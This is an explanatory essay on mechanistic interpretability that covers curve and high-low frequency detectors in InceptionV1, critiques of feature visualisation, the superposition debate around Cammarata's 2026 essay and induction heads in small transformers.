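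There is less evidence for this case than for the curve detectors. Synthetic tests take much more effort for a dog's head than for an arc, and in 2020 the team had not yet tested its account by editing the weights. The team also acknowledged that some more direct connections bypass the left and right pathways.

A person might expect to find detectors for dog heads and curves in an image classifier, which raises the worry that researchers can read only the circuits they already had in mind. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a feature that nobody on the team had predicted. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a fire when one side of a region has fine detail and the other is smooth, as when a hummingbird's feathers stand out against a blurred background.

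The weights show how these detectors work. The strongest connections to them come from two groups of neurons in the previous layer, one responding to fine texture and the other to smooth texture, both largely regardless of direction. Each detector has positive weights from the fine-texture group on one side and negative weights on the other, and the reverse for the smooth-texture group. All fifteen detectors use the same two groups and differ only in the spatial arrangement of the weights. The team confirmed the groups' roles by testing them on synthetic patterns of different frequencies.

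In the next layer, the detectors mainly help to find the boundaries of objects. Of the twenty neurons most strongly connected to them, eight detect boundaries of some kind, and these mostly respond regardless of which side has the fine detail. Neuron 181 in layer conv2d2 did not completely fit the account. It already detects contrasts between textures, so the team expected its weights to one of the fifteen detectors to form a stripe down the middle, but they resembled those of an ordinary fine-texture neuron.

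Similar high-low frequency detectors appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network, and the team found the same two-part construction in several other networks. Matching curve detectors exist in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The high-low frequency detectors are better evidence for universality because their comparison covers the weights as well as the responses.

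### Small weights and selected neurons

The account of the curve detectors covers their large weights, but Olah and colleagues acknowledged many smaller ones whose role they did not understand. One small weight has little effect, but a hundred connections that each contribute 0.02 add 2 to a neuron's total, more than the wheels contributed to the invented car neuron. The handmade detectors suggest that curve detection doesn't need the small weights, but they can't show what else those weights do. Olah and colleagues also did not rule out that the original detectors respond to some rare second stimulus.

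The selection of neurons is a bigger limitation. Zimmermann and colleagues put the number of units in InceptionV1 at roughly seven thousand. The ten curve detectors and fifteen high-low frequency detectors make up less than half of one percent of them, and all are in early layers, where features are simplest. Neurons become harder to interpret only one layer later. In photographs, neuron 4a:406 responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, but without the photographs it looks like a curve detector with confusing responses at two other angles. *Curve Detectors* treats it as a tilted circle detector and concedes that this description is a judgement call.

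*Curve Detectors* answers the complaint about effort by distinguishing a full investigation from a basic understanding. The full investigation took months, but the team understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, and it found the same for neurons at other depths. Looking up a feature visualisation and some dataset examples takes seconds, and the paper argues that together they are strong evidence of what a neuron does. For most of the network, then, the account of what each neuron does depends on how far people can trust those images.

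### Doubts about feature visualisation

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that feature visualisations can be completely misleading. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. To do this, they added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during optimisation. On a photograph, the classifier shuts off the path from an existing doughnut unit, and on a synthetic image it shuts off the path from the feather unit. They did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 and could make the visualisations show whatever they liked, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

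Nobody expects training to produce such a classifier by accident, so the more relevant test used an ordinary InceptionV1. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in the preceding layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations layer by layer and found that, through the first two thirds of the network, activations for photographs of a class resembled those for its visualisation about as little as they resembled those for photographs of other classes. The similarity to the visualisation rose only in the last third.

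They also proved that the problem does not depend on how the images are made. A feature visualisation finds an input that maximises a neuron's activation, and a maximum reveals little about the rest of a function. The car neuron from the first section illustrates this. If its three inputs range from 0 to 1, its activation is highest, at 2.0, with full wheels, full windows and no fur. Changing the weight on fur from −2.0 to −0.1 leaves the maximum at the same value and in the same place, and the minimum is still 0. But for a photograph of a dog in front of a car, with inputs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the original neuron's total is −0.5, so its activation is 0, while the altered neuron's activation is 1.21. Someone who had seen only the two extremes could not tell whether the activation on this photograph would be closer to the top of the range or the bottom. The theorem extends this to neural networks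 in general. Without further knowledge of the function, no method that uses only the extremes can guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint of the range.

These results do little to weaken the case for curve detectors. The test on InceptionV1 concerned units in its last layer, which represent whole classes of object, and the theorem concerns people who know only the extremes. The curve team had raised the same worry about extreme stimuli, so it examined photographs across the whole range of activations, as well as the weights. The results do weaken the claim that a glance at a visualisation is enough. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis. Like Olah's team, they advise combining it with dataset examples, but they add that even the combination may be unreliable, because dataset examples can be manipulated too.

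Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much people learn about a unit from a glance at example images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that weakly activated it, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses covering 767 units in nine models, which ranged in size from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million).

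People chose correctly about 80% of the time when the examples were natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs in every model. Neither larger models nor newer designs were easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Training on 400 million images instead of one million made no practical difference.

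The 80% also came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the most and least activating in the dataset. When the researchers used photographs with slightly less extreme activations in two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply with natural examples and fell nearly to chance with feature visualisations. Most of a neuron's activity lies in this weaker range, as the curve team also found.

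The participants had eighteen images and no access to weights, so the experiment does not test the arguments that made the case for curve detectors strong. It does suggest that those arguments are necessary, and that researchers would have to repeat much of the slow work for each new family of neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation their assumption that a network represents each feature with a single unit. InceptionV1 contains exceptions, including a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

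## The cat-and-car neuron and the dispute over superposition

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation of the neuron produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues considered whether these had a feature in common and decided that they did not.

Olah and colleagues also described a circuit that seemed to explain where such neurons come from. InceptionV1 has a fairly clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this detector's signal across a group of neurons that mostly respond to dogs, instead of refining it. They called this superposition and presumed that it lets a network fit more features into a limited number of neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer could still recover the car from the combined activity of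 the dog neurons.

Polysemantic neurons threaten the circuits programme because researchers need to interpret individual weights. If a wheel detector connects to a car detector with a weight of 0.8, wheels are evidence of a car. If each neuron has five meanings, that one weight covers 25 pairs of meanings, which researchers cannot consider separately. A path through three such neurons has 125 possible readings. Olah and colleagues hoped either to train networks without polysemantic neurons or to "unfold" a network into pure features. Researchers later attempted this unfolding with sparse autoencoders.

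### Why a network might share its neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training ever produces this kind of sharing. The Anthropic team used tiny networks and made up the features, so they knew what each network had to represent.

The input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes these n numbers into a smaller number m of hidden values, then tries to reconstruct the originals:

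h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers gave to feature i. Without the ReLU, the network can do no better than keep the m most important features and drop the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. In one experiment, a network had 20 features and five hidden values. When every feature was always active, it stored the five most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the other fifteen. As features became rarer, it stored more and more of them in directions that overlapped.

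The smallest possible case, in which two equally important features have to fit into one hidden value, shows why rarity matters. The network could store only the first feature and always output the average for the second, or it could store both as h = x₁ − x₂. The ReLU then recovers x₁ from h and x₂ from −h. Recovery is exact when only one feature is active, but two active features partly cancel.

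If each feature is active with probability p, dropping the second feature gives an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4, while sharing gives p²/3. The error is 0.083 for dropping and 0.333 for sharing when both features are always active, but 0.031 and 0.003 when each is active a tenth of the time. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7, or about 0.57.

The best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1 between these two arrangements, as p falls below 4/7. Elhage, Hume and colleagues called such a jump a phase change. They varied both the sparsity and the importance of the second feature, and found three regions: one where the hidden value represents only the first feature, one where it represents both, and one where it represents only the second. The boundaries between the regions were sharp, and the results from trained networks roughly matched the calculations.

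### Five features in two dimensions

With five features and two hidden values, the network stored two features when all five were always active and four when each was absent 80% of the time. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Call the features A to E and give each a direction of length 1, with 72 degrees between neighbours. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for features that are not neighbours. A bias of −0.31 on every output cancels the overlap between neighbours. The network then reconstructs the features as follows, when each active feature has a value of 1:

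| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B, which are neighbours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C, which are not | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, its output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 and every other output is 0. When A and C are active together, the output for A is 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which ReLU turns into 0, and the output for C becomes 0 in the same way. B lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, which leaves 0.31 after the bias. The only positive output is therefore for B, a feature that was absent from the input.

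How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature is active 5% of the time, exactly one is active on about 20% of inputs, and a pair like A and C is active with no others on about 1%. If each feature is active half the time, each situation occurs on about 16% of inputs.

A single hidden value looks polysemantic when examined alone. If A points along the first hidden value, the five features change that value by 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so it responds to all of them even though they are unrelated. Someone who knew the five directions could still read the features correctly most of the time.

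These experiments prove that ordinary training can produce superposition. But the researchers made the features independent and gave the network too few hidden values to store them separately, so the experiments could not show whether superposition is why 4e:55 responds to cats and cars.

### A V shape

Nick Cammarata, who had helped write "Zoom In" and led the work on curve detectors, later concluded that it was not. On 15 October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and the rest of the field had misread the evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the internals of AI models.

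Cammarata went back to the grid of images for 4e:55 and asked what single thing the neuron might detect. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes him as saying he decided almost at once that it was a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also fires for V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or shape common to several kinds of object.

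The pool tables and flames are good evidence for the V shape, since nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars". The V shape explains the cat's legs less well, and it does not explain why feature visualisation produced whiskers and shiny metal. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. That is a weaker claim than calling the neuron a V detector. Researchers could test how strongly the neuron responds to a V without fur or metal by using drawn shapes, which helped to settle what the curve detectors do.

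His argument about the car circuit is a stronger objection to the case for superposition. In the toy models, the network stores features in overlapping directions and then uses Wᵀ to recover them. If the car circuit worked the same way, a later neuron would recover the car from the dog neurons. Cammarata says no neuron does this, and that the spread of the car signal was ordinary generalisation. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

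Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1. The team had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer. He changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then varied the network's size by a factor of 300 and found that neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons, those neurons should instead have mixed unrelated features the most.

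This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, whose participants found neurons in newer image models no easier to interpret than those in InceptionV1. But the participants saw only a few example images for each neuron, while Cammarata had spent years studying such neurons and could also examine circuits.

### Neurons that branch

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it first detected, and then things related to those. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common. The idea first appeared in a 2021 paper he worked on, but he had not yet watched neurons develop over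 training.

Other cases look arbitrary only because the observer lacks information. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses in an encoded format. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words too.

Recursive generalisation and superposition make different predictions about how a neuron acquired its meanings. If the neuron branched, researchers should be able to trace each new meaning back to an earlier one. If it took on a feature because a slot was free, that link need not exist. But branching explanations can be too easy to construct, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things.

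### What the 90% figure counts

The essay's most widely reported figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the model's "neuron poles" have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). InceptionV1's neurons have only one pole, because ReLU removes negative values. In many current language models, a neuron's activation is a gate value multiplied by an "up" value. With a gate of 1.8, an up value of 1.5 gives an activation of 2.7, and an up value of −1.5 gives −2.7. When the sign flips, the neuron's effects on the rest of the model reverse, so its two poles can do different jobs.

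Counting poles rather than neurons makes a high score easier to reach. A hypothetical neuron that detected contracts with positive activations and football with negative ones would add two clean poles to the total, even though most people would call the neuron itself polysemantic.

Cammarata says the figure also depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations, the neuron's depth in the network, and what the judge counts as one job. For instance, one neuron fires most strongly for the Titanic, and more weakly for voyages in general and for steam engines. A software tool reported that it also had unrelated jobs. When Cammarata looked at these, the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

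He may well be right about "boat", but revising a judgement after seeing the answer carries the same risk as the curve team's reinterpretation of its labelled images. In the sets he examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. He acknowledges that these samples are small, and says he included an overall number only because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

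Many reports compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023. That year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for the neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. By the project's loosest measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

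The 2026 audit used a different model, better tools and a different test, and it counted poles instead of neurons. A neuron that responds mainly to the Titanic might still fail the 2023 test if the written explanation didn't predict its weaker activations. thezvi, who considers the essay good work, also says interpretability did not really jump from 1.7% to 90%.

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata examined a random sample of 500 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons with the help of modern AI tools, and that he estimates about 70% have one main meaning. With a sample of that size, chance would shift the result by only about four percentage points either way. The definition of "one main meaning" is a larger source of uncertainty, and the essay's critics focused on it.

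### Too loose a meaning, or too small an advance

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose. According to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

*NeuronScope* (January 2026), a method for explaining polysemantic neurons, shows how much the answer depends on who is judging. It breaks the explanation of a neuron into separate conditions and groups these by meaning. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, it found an average of about five groups per neuron. If all five count as separate meanings, the problem of 25 connections returns, but some of the groups may be closely related. One neuron's groups were words that express a cause and words used as prepositions. One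 researcher might call these two jobs, and another might call them a single job with variations.

Nanda also worries that someone may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that it does nothing else. Even a complete description of each neuron might not show what a combination of them does. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation.

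Much of the excitement came from people outside interpretability. In a post that thezvi quotes, Evžen Wybitul wrote that, among the reactions he saw, people at OpenAI who work on other things were awed by the essay, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought it was fine.

### Later tests of the claim

On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical companion promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to only a few of the many smaller sub-networks, or experts.

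They first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, which raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into modes, according to which earlier parts of the network caused them and which later parts used them. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One exception was a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

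Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether it was useful. A model given only the description could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because most random text is unrelated to any particular neuron. Simulating the activations token by token is harder. For strong activations, the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

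These tests answer the complaint about loose definitions better than the audit did, because a vague label would predict little. The paper also claims less than the essay's title does. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions, possibly more than one.

Other researchers had reached related conclusions independently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that ordinary neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program,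 and in text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This does not rule out neurons that contribute different concepts on different occasions.

inneratom-ai independently checked the sparsity result by allowing the loss to rise by the same 2.9% in 23 open models and measuring how many neurons each had to keep. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a list of 286,000 labels would be too long for anyone to read as an explanation of one word.

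The same study also counted neurons in the shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. Including them makes the model Goodfire tested look less sparse, since under Goodfire's rule it keeps about 18% of its activeneurons, up from 7.8%. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90% figure. Doing so would require independent people or models to label the neurons.

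Labels may also depend on the texts used to find them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) says that researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's description could predict its activations well on ordinary text and still miss what it does in those situations.

### Coherent neurons and spare features

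Much of the dispute conflates whether individual neurons have coherent meanings with whether networks hold more features than neurons. Small examples show that answering one question does not answer the other.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features, cats and cars. Cats give the neurons activations of 0.7 and 0.7, while cars give them 0.7 and −0.7. The first neuron responds equally to both, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. A polysemantic neuron therefore does not prove superposition.

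A layer might have three neurons that cleanly detect V shapes, fur and metal. A cat's face activates the first two, a car's front activates the first and third, a rug activates only the second, and a saucepan only the third. These are four directions in a layer of three neurons, and the cat and car directions overlap by 0.5, more than neighbours in the pentagon do. Yet each neuron has only one meaning. The layer holds more features than neurons if "cat's face" counts as a feature, but not if it is a combination of two. Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature that would settle this.

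The evidence from late 2026 favours Cammarata's view that neurons have coherent meanings, at least for strong activations in the models that he and others have examined. The evidence is weaker on whether networks hold more features than neurons. If he is right about the car circuit, the programme's original example of superposition in a real network was mistaken. But the toy models still show that training can produce superposition, and labelling neurons does not show how many features a network holds.

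Some features might exist only as patterns of weak activation across many neurons. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah's suggestion that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Loss rose only slightly when Tigges and colleagues removed weak activations, which limits how much such patterns can matter on average, but they could still matter a lot on rare tokens. If losing a feature added 5 to the loss on one token in 10,000, the average would rise by only 0.0005. Researchers who label neurons one at a time from their strongest activations would also miss such a feature.

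## Induction heads in small transformers

When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they could make little sense of most neurons but made faster progress with attention heads, the components that move information between words. They examined the weights of these heads and found an algorithm for continuing a repeated phrase.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of around 50,000. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. For example, logits of 3, 0 and 0 become probabilities of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045.

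The embedding turns each token into a list of numbers, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every later layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream is a running sum. The unembedding then converts the final sum into logits.

An ordinary layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block contains several heads, each of which copies information from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP block contains the neurons and works on each position separately.

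The work on InceptionV1 began by identifying what neurons detect, but Elhage and colleagues could rarely do this in a transformer. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The residual stream was no easier to label. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a single number in the stream to mean anything. Attention was also new, because a head computes which positions to read from for each text, whereas a curve detector has one fixed weight for each position in its grid.

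Elhage and colleagues trained models with attention blocks and no MLP blocks. MLP blocks hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the team called leaving them out a major weakness. However, models without MLP blocks only multiply and add matrices, apart from the softmax in each head and a rescaling step that the team set aside. Researchers can do this matrix arithmetic on paper.

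### Where to look and what to copy

The derivation needs a few symbols. The sizes are those of a typical model in the study, with 12 heads per layer.

| Symbol | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| tⱼ | The token at position j, as a list with a 1 for that token and 0 for all others | 50,000 |
| W_E | Embedding | 768 × 50,000 |
| xⱼ | Residual stream at position j | 768 |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | A head's query, key and value weights | 64 × 768 each |
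| W_O | A head's output weights | 768 × 64 |
| W_U | Unembedding | 50,000 × 768 |

A head at position i computes a query, W_Q xᵢ, and compares it with a key, W_K xⱼ, for each position j up to and including i. Multiplying the two gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The head then averages the values W_V xⱼ according to those weights, multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the stream at position i. Written out, this is

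scoreᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

An attention head's four weight matrices appear only in two products, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK and OV circuits. The QK circuit, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what it copies from them. Researchers can study the two circuits separately by recording the attention weights from one run and holding those weights fixed, which makes the model's logits a linear function of the tokens.

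In the first layer, the stream contains only embedded tokens, so xⱼ = W_E tⱼ. Substituting this gives two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

- W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E shows how strongly each token attends to each other token.
- W_U W_OV W_E shows how attending to a token changes the logit of each possible next token.

This solves the problem of the car neuron's unnamed inputs. Each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but every entry is labelled with two tokens.

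### Models with zero, one and two layers

A model with no layers embeds a token and immediately unembeds it:

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ

A transformer with no attention layers can use only the current token to predict the next one, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack".

With one layer, each head h adds a term of its own:

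logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U W_OVʰ W_E tⱼ

Each new term links an earlier token, which need not be adjacent, to the current token and the next one. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram. For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", one head raises the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". Most heads mainly copy, meaning they raise the logit of whatever token they attend to. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads showed strong signs of this.

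The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. Suppose a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit links "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but nothing in the head links all three words. It must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights. They said they understood the one-layer model much as someone might understand a large database, knowing fully how it works but unable to hold all the entries in memory.

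In a two-layer model, a second-layer head can use the output of first-layer heads in its query, key or value, which is called composition. V-composition, through the value, chains two copying steps together. Q-composition and K-composition, through the query and the key, change which positions the second-layer head attends to, which allows attention patterns that no single head can produce.

Elhage and colleagues examined one two-layer model in detail. Removing the V-composition terms barely affected its loss. The important link was K-composition between several second-layer heads and one first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token. A 2023 correction reported that a software bug had made the model look simpler than it was. The main link remained, but two of the second-layer heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

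### How an induction head continues a pattern

The second-layer heads were induction heads. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head raises the probability of B. Consider the sequence A B C A, with invented scores:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Added by the previous-token head | nothing useful | "preceded by A" | "preceded by B" | "preceded by C" |
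| Score, seen from position 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention from position 4 | 0.007 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

First, the previous-token head copies each token one place forward, so the stream at position 2 holds both "B" and "preceded by A". At position 4, the induction head's query carries the current token, A, and its keys carry the "preceded by" information, so the query matches only the key at position 2. The OV circuit then copies B from that position and raises its logit. If the text continues with B, the same steps at the next position predict C, so the head can repeat a whole passage.

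A single layer cannot do this, because a first-layer score depends only on the two tokens being compared, and the fact that A came before B is not part of the token B. With two layers, the stream at position 2 is

x₂ = W_E t_B + W_OVᵖʳᵉᵛ W_E t_A

where "prev" marks the previous-token head. Putting this into the induction head's score adds the term

t_Aᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OVᵖʳᵉᵛ W_E) t_A

The matrix in brackets compares the current token with the token before each earlier position. If its diagonal entries are large and positive, every token matches itself.

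Elhage and colleagues tested this account in two ways. They gave the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where statistics about English are no help, and the heads still attended to the correct positions. They also computed the eigenvalues of the matching matrix and of the OV circuit. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that tokens tend to match or promote themselves. Both sets were overwhelmingly positive for every induction head. The team had chosen these heads for strong K-composition, which does not require positive eigenvalues, so the second test could have failed.

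Language researchers had studied attention patterns for years, but an induction head's pattern alone would show only that it attends to B, not that it does so because of the earlier A. Gradients can also miss the earlier token's role. An attention weight w changes with its score at a rate of w(1 − w), which is about 0.02 when the weight is 0.98, compared with a maximum of 0.25. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a gradient-based method may therefore attribute little of the output to the key, and so to the token that made the match possible.

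### The bump in the training loss

In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt to make better predictions without any change to its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might provide most of this ability in transformers of every size. To do so, the heads would have to match similar phrases as well as copy exact repeats. Having seen A* followed by B*, they would respond to a similar A with a similar B.

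"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models, including small ones of one to six layers, with and without MLP blocks, and a series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Because the weights of models with MLP blocks were too hard to read, the paper defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raise that token's logit.

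In models with more than one layer, in-context learning developed suddenly. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap in loss grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability about 1.5 times higher. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the training loss. One-layer models had neither. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

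The shared timing may reflect a common cause. At this point in training, a model might learn to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility and noted that they had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training.

They therefore changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. In "smeared key" models, each head blends the key at a position with the key before it:

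kⱼ ← σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number that training adjusts, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

The most direct evidence came from ablation, which means removing a component to see what changes. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared without the induction heads. The team ran no ablations on its large models because they would have cost too much.

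"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives examples from a model with 13 billion parameters, in which some heads that copied random tokens also matched more abstract patterns. When the text included a translation of the same sentence, one head attended to the translated word that corresponded to the next word. Another worked on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "gray pineapple: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type.

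The last two arguments rested on reasoning. The mechanism itself should help prediction and could plausibly work on abstract features, and the training curves of small and large models looked alike. Olsson and colleagues graded their overall case as follows:

| Claim about in-context learning | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
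| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "Medium" rating in the bottom right cell seems generous because of a result that Olsson and colleagues listed as a curiosity. After the bump, the gap in loss between tokens 50 and 500 was about 0.4 for every model, from two layers to 40. Large models gained nearly all their advantage over small ones early in the text, mostly within the first ten tokens, which this measure excludes. Since it gives a tiny model and one with 13 billion parameters about the same score, it is unlikely to capture what people value in large models' use of a prompt.

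### Copying and learning from examples

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues deliberately chose the broader measure. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested both measures in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

Researchers compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the prompt demonstrates. To find function-vector heads, they averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then shuffled the answers in other prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. If the probability of the correct answer rose, the head had supplied information about the task.

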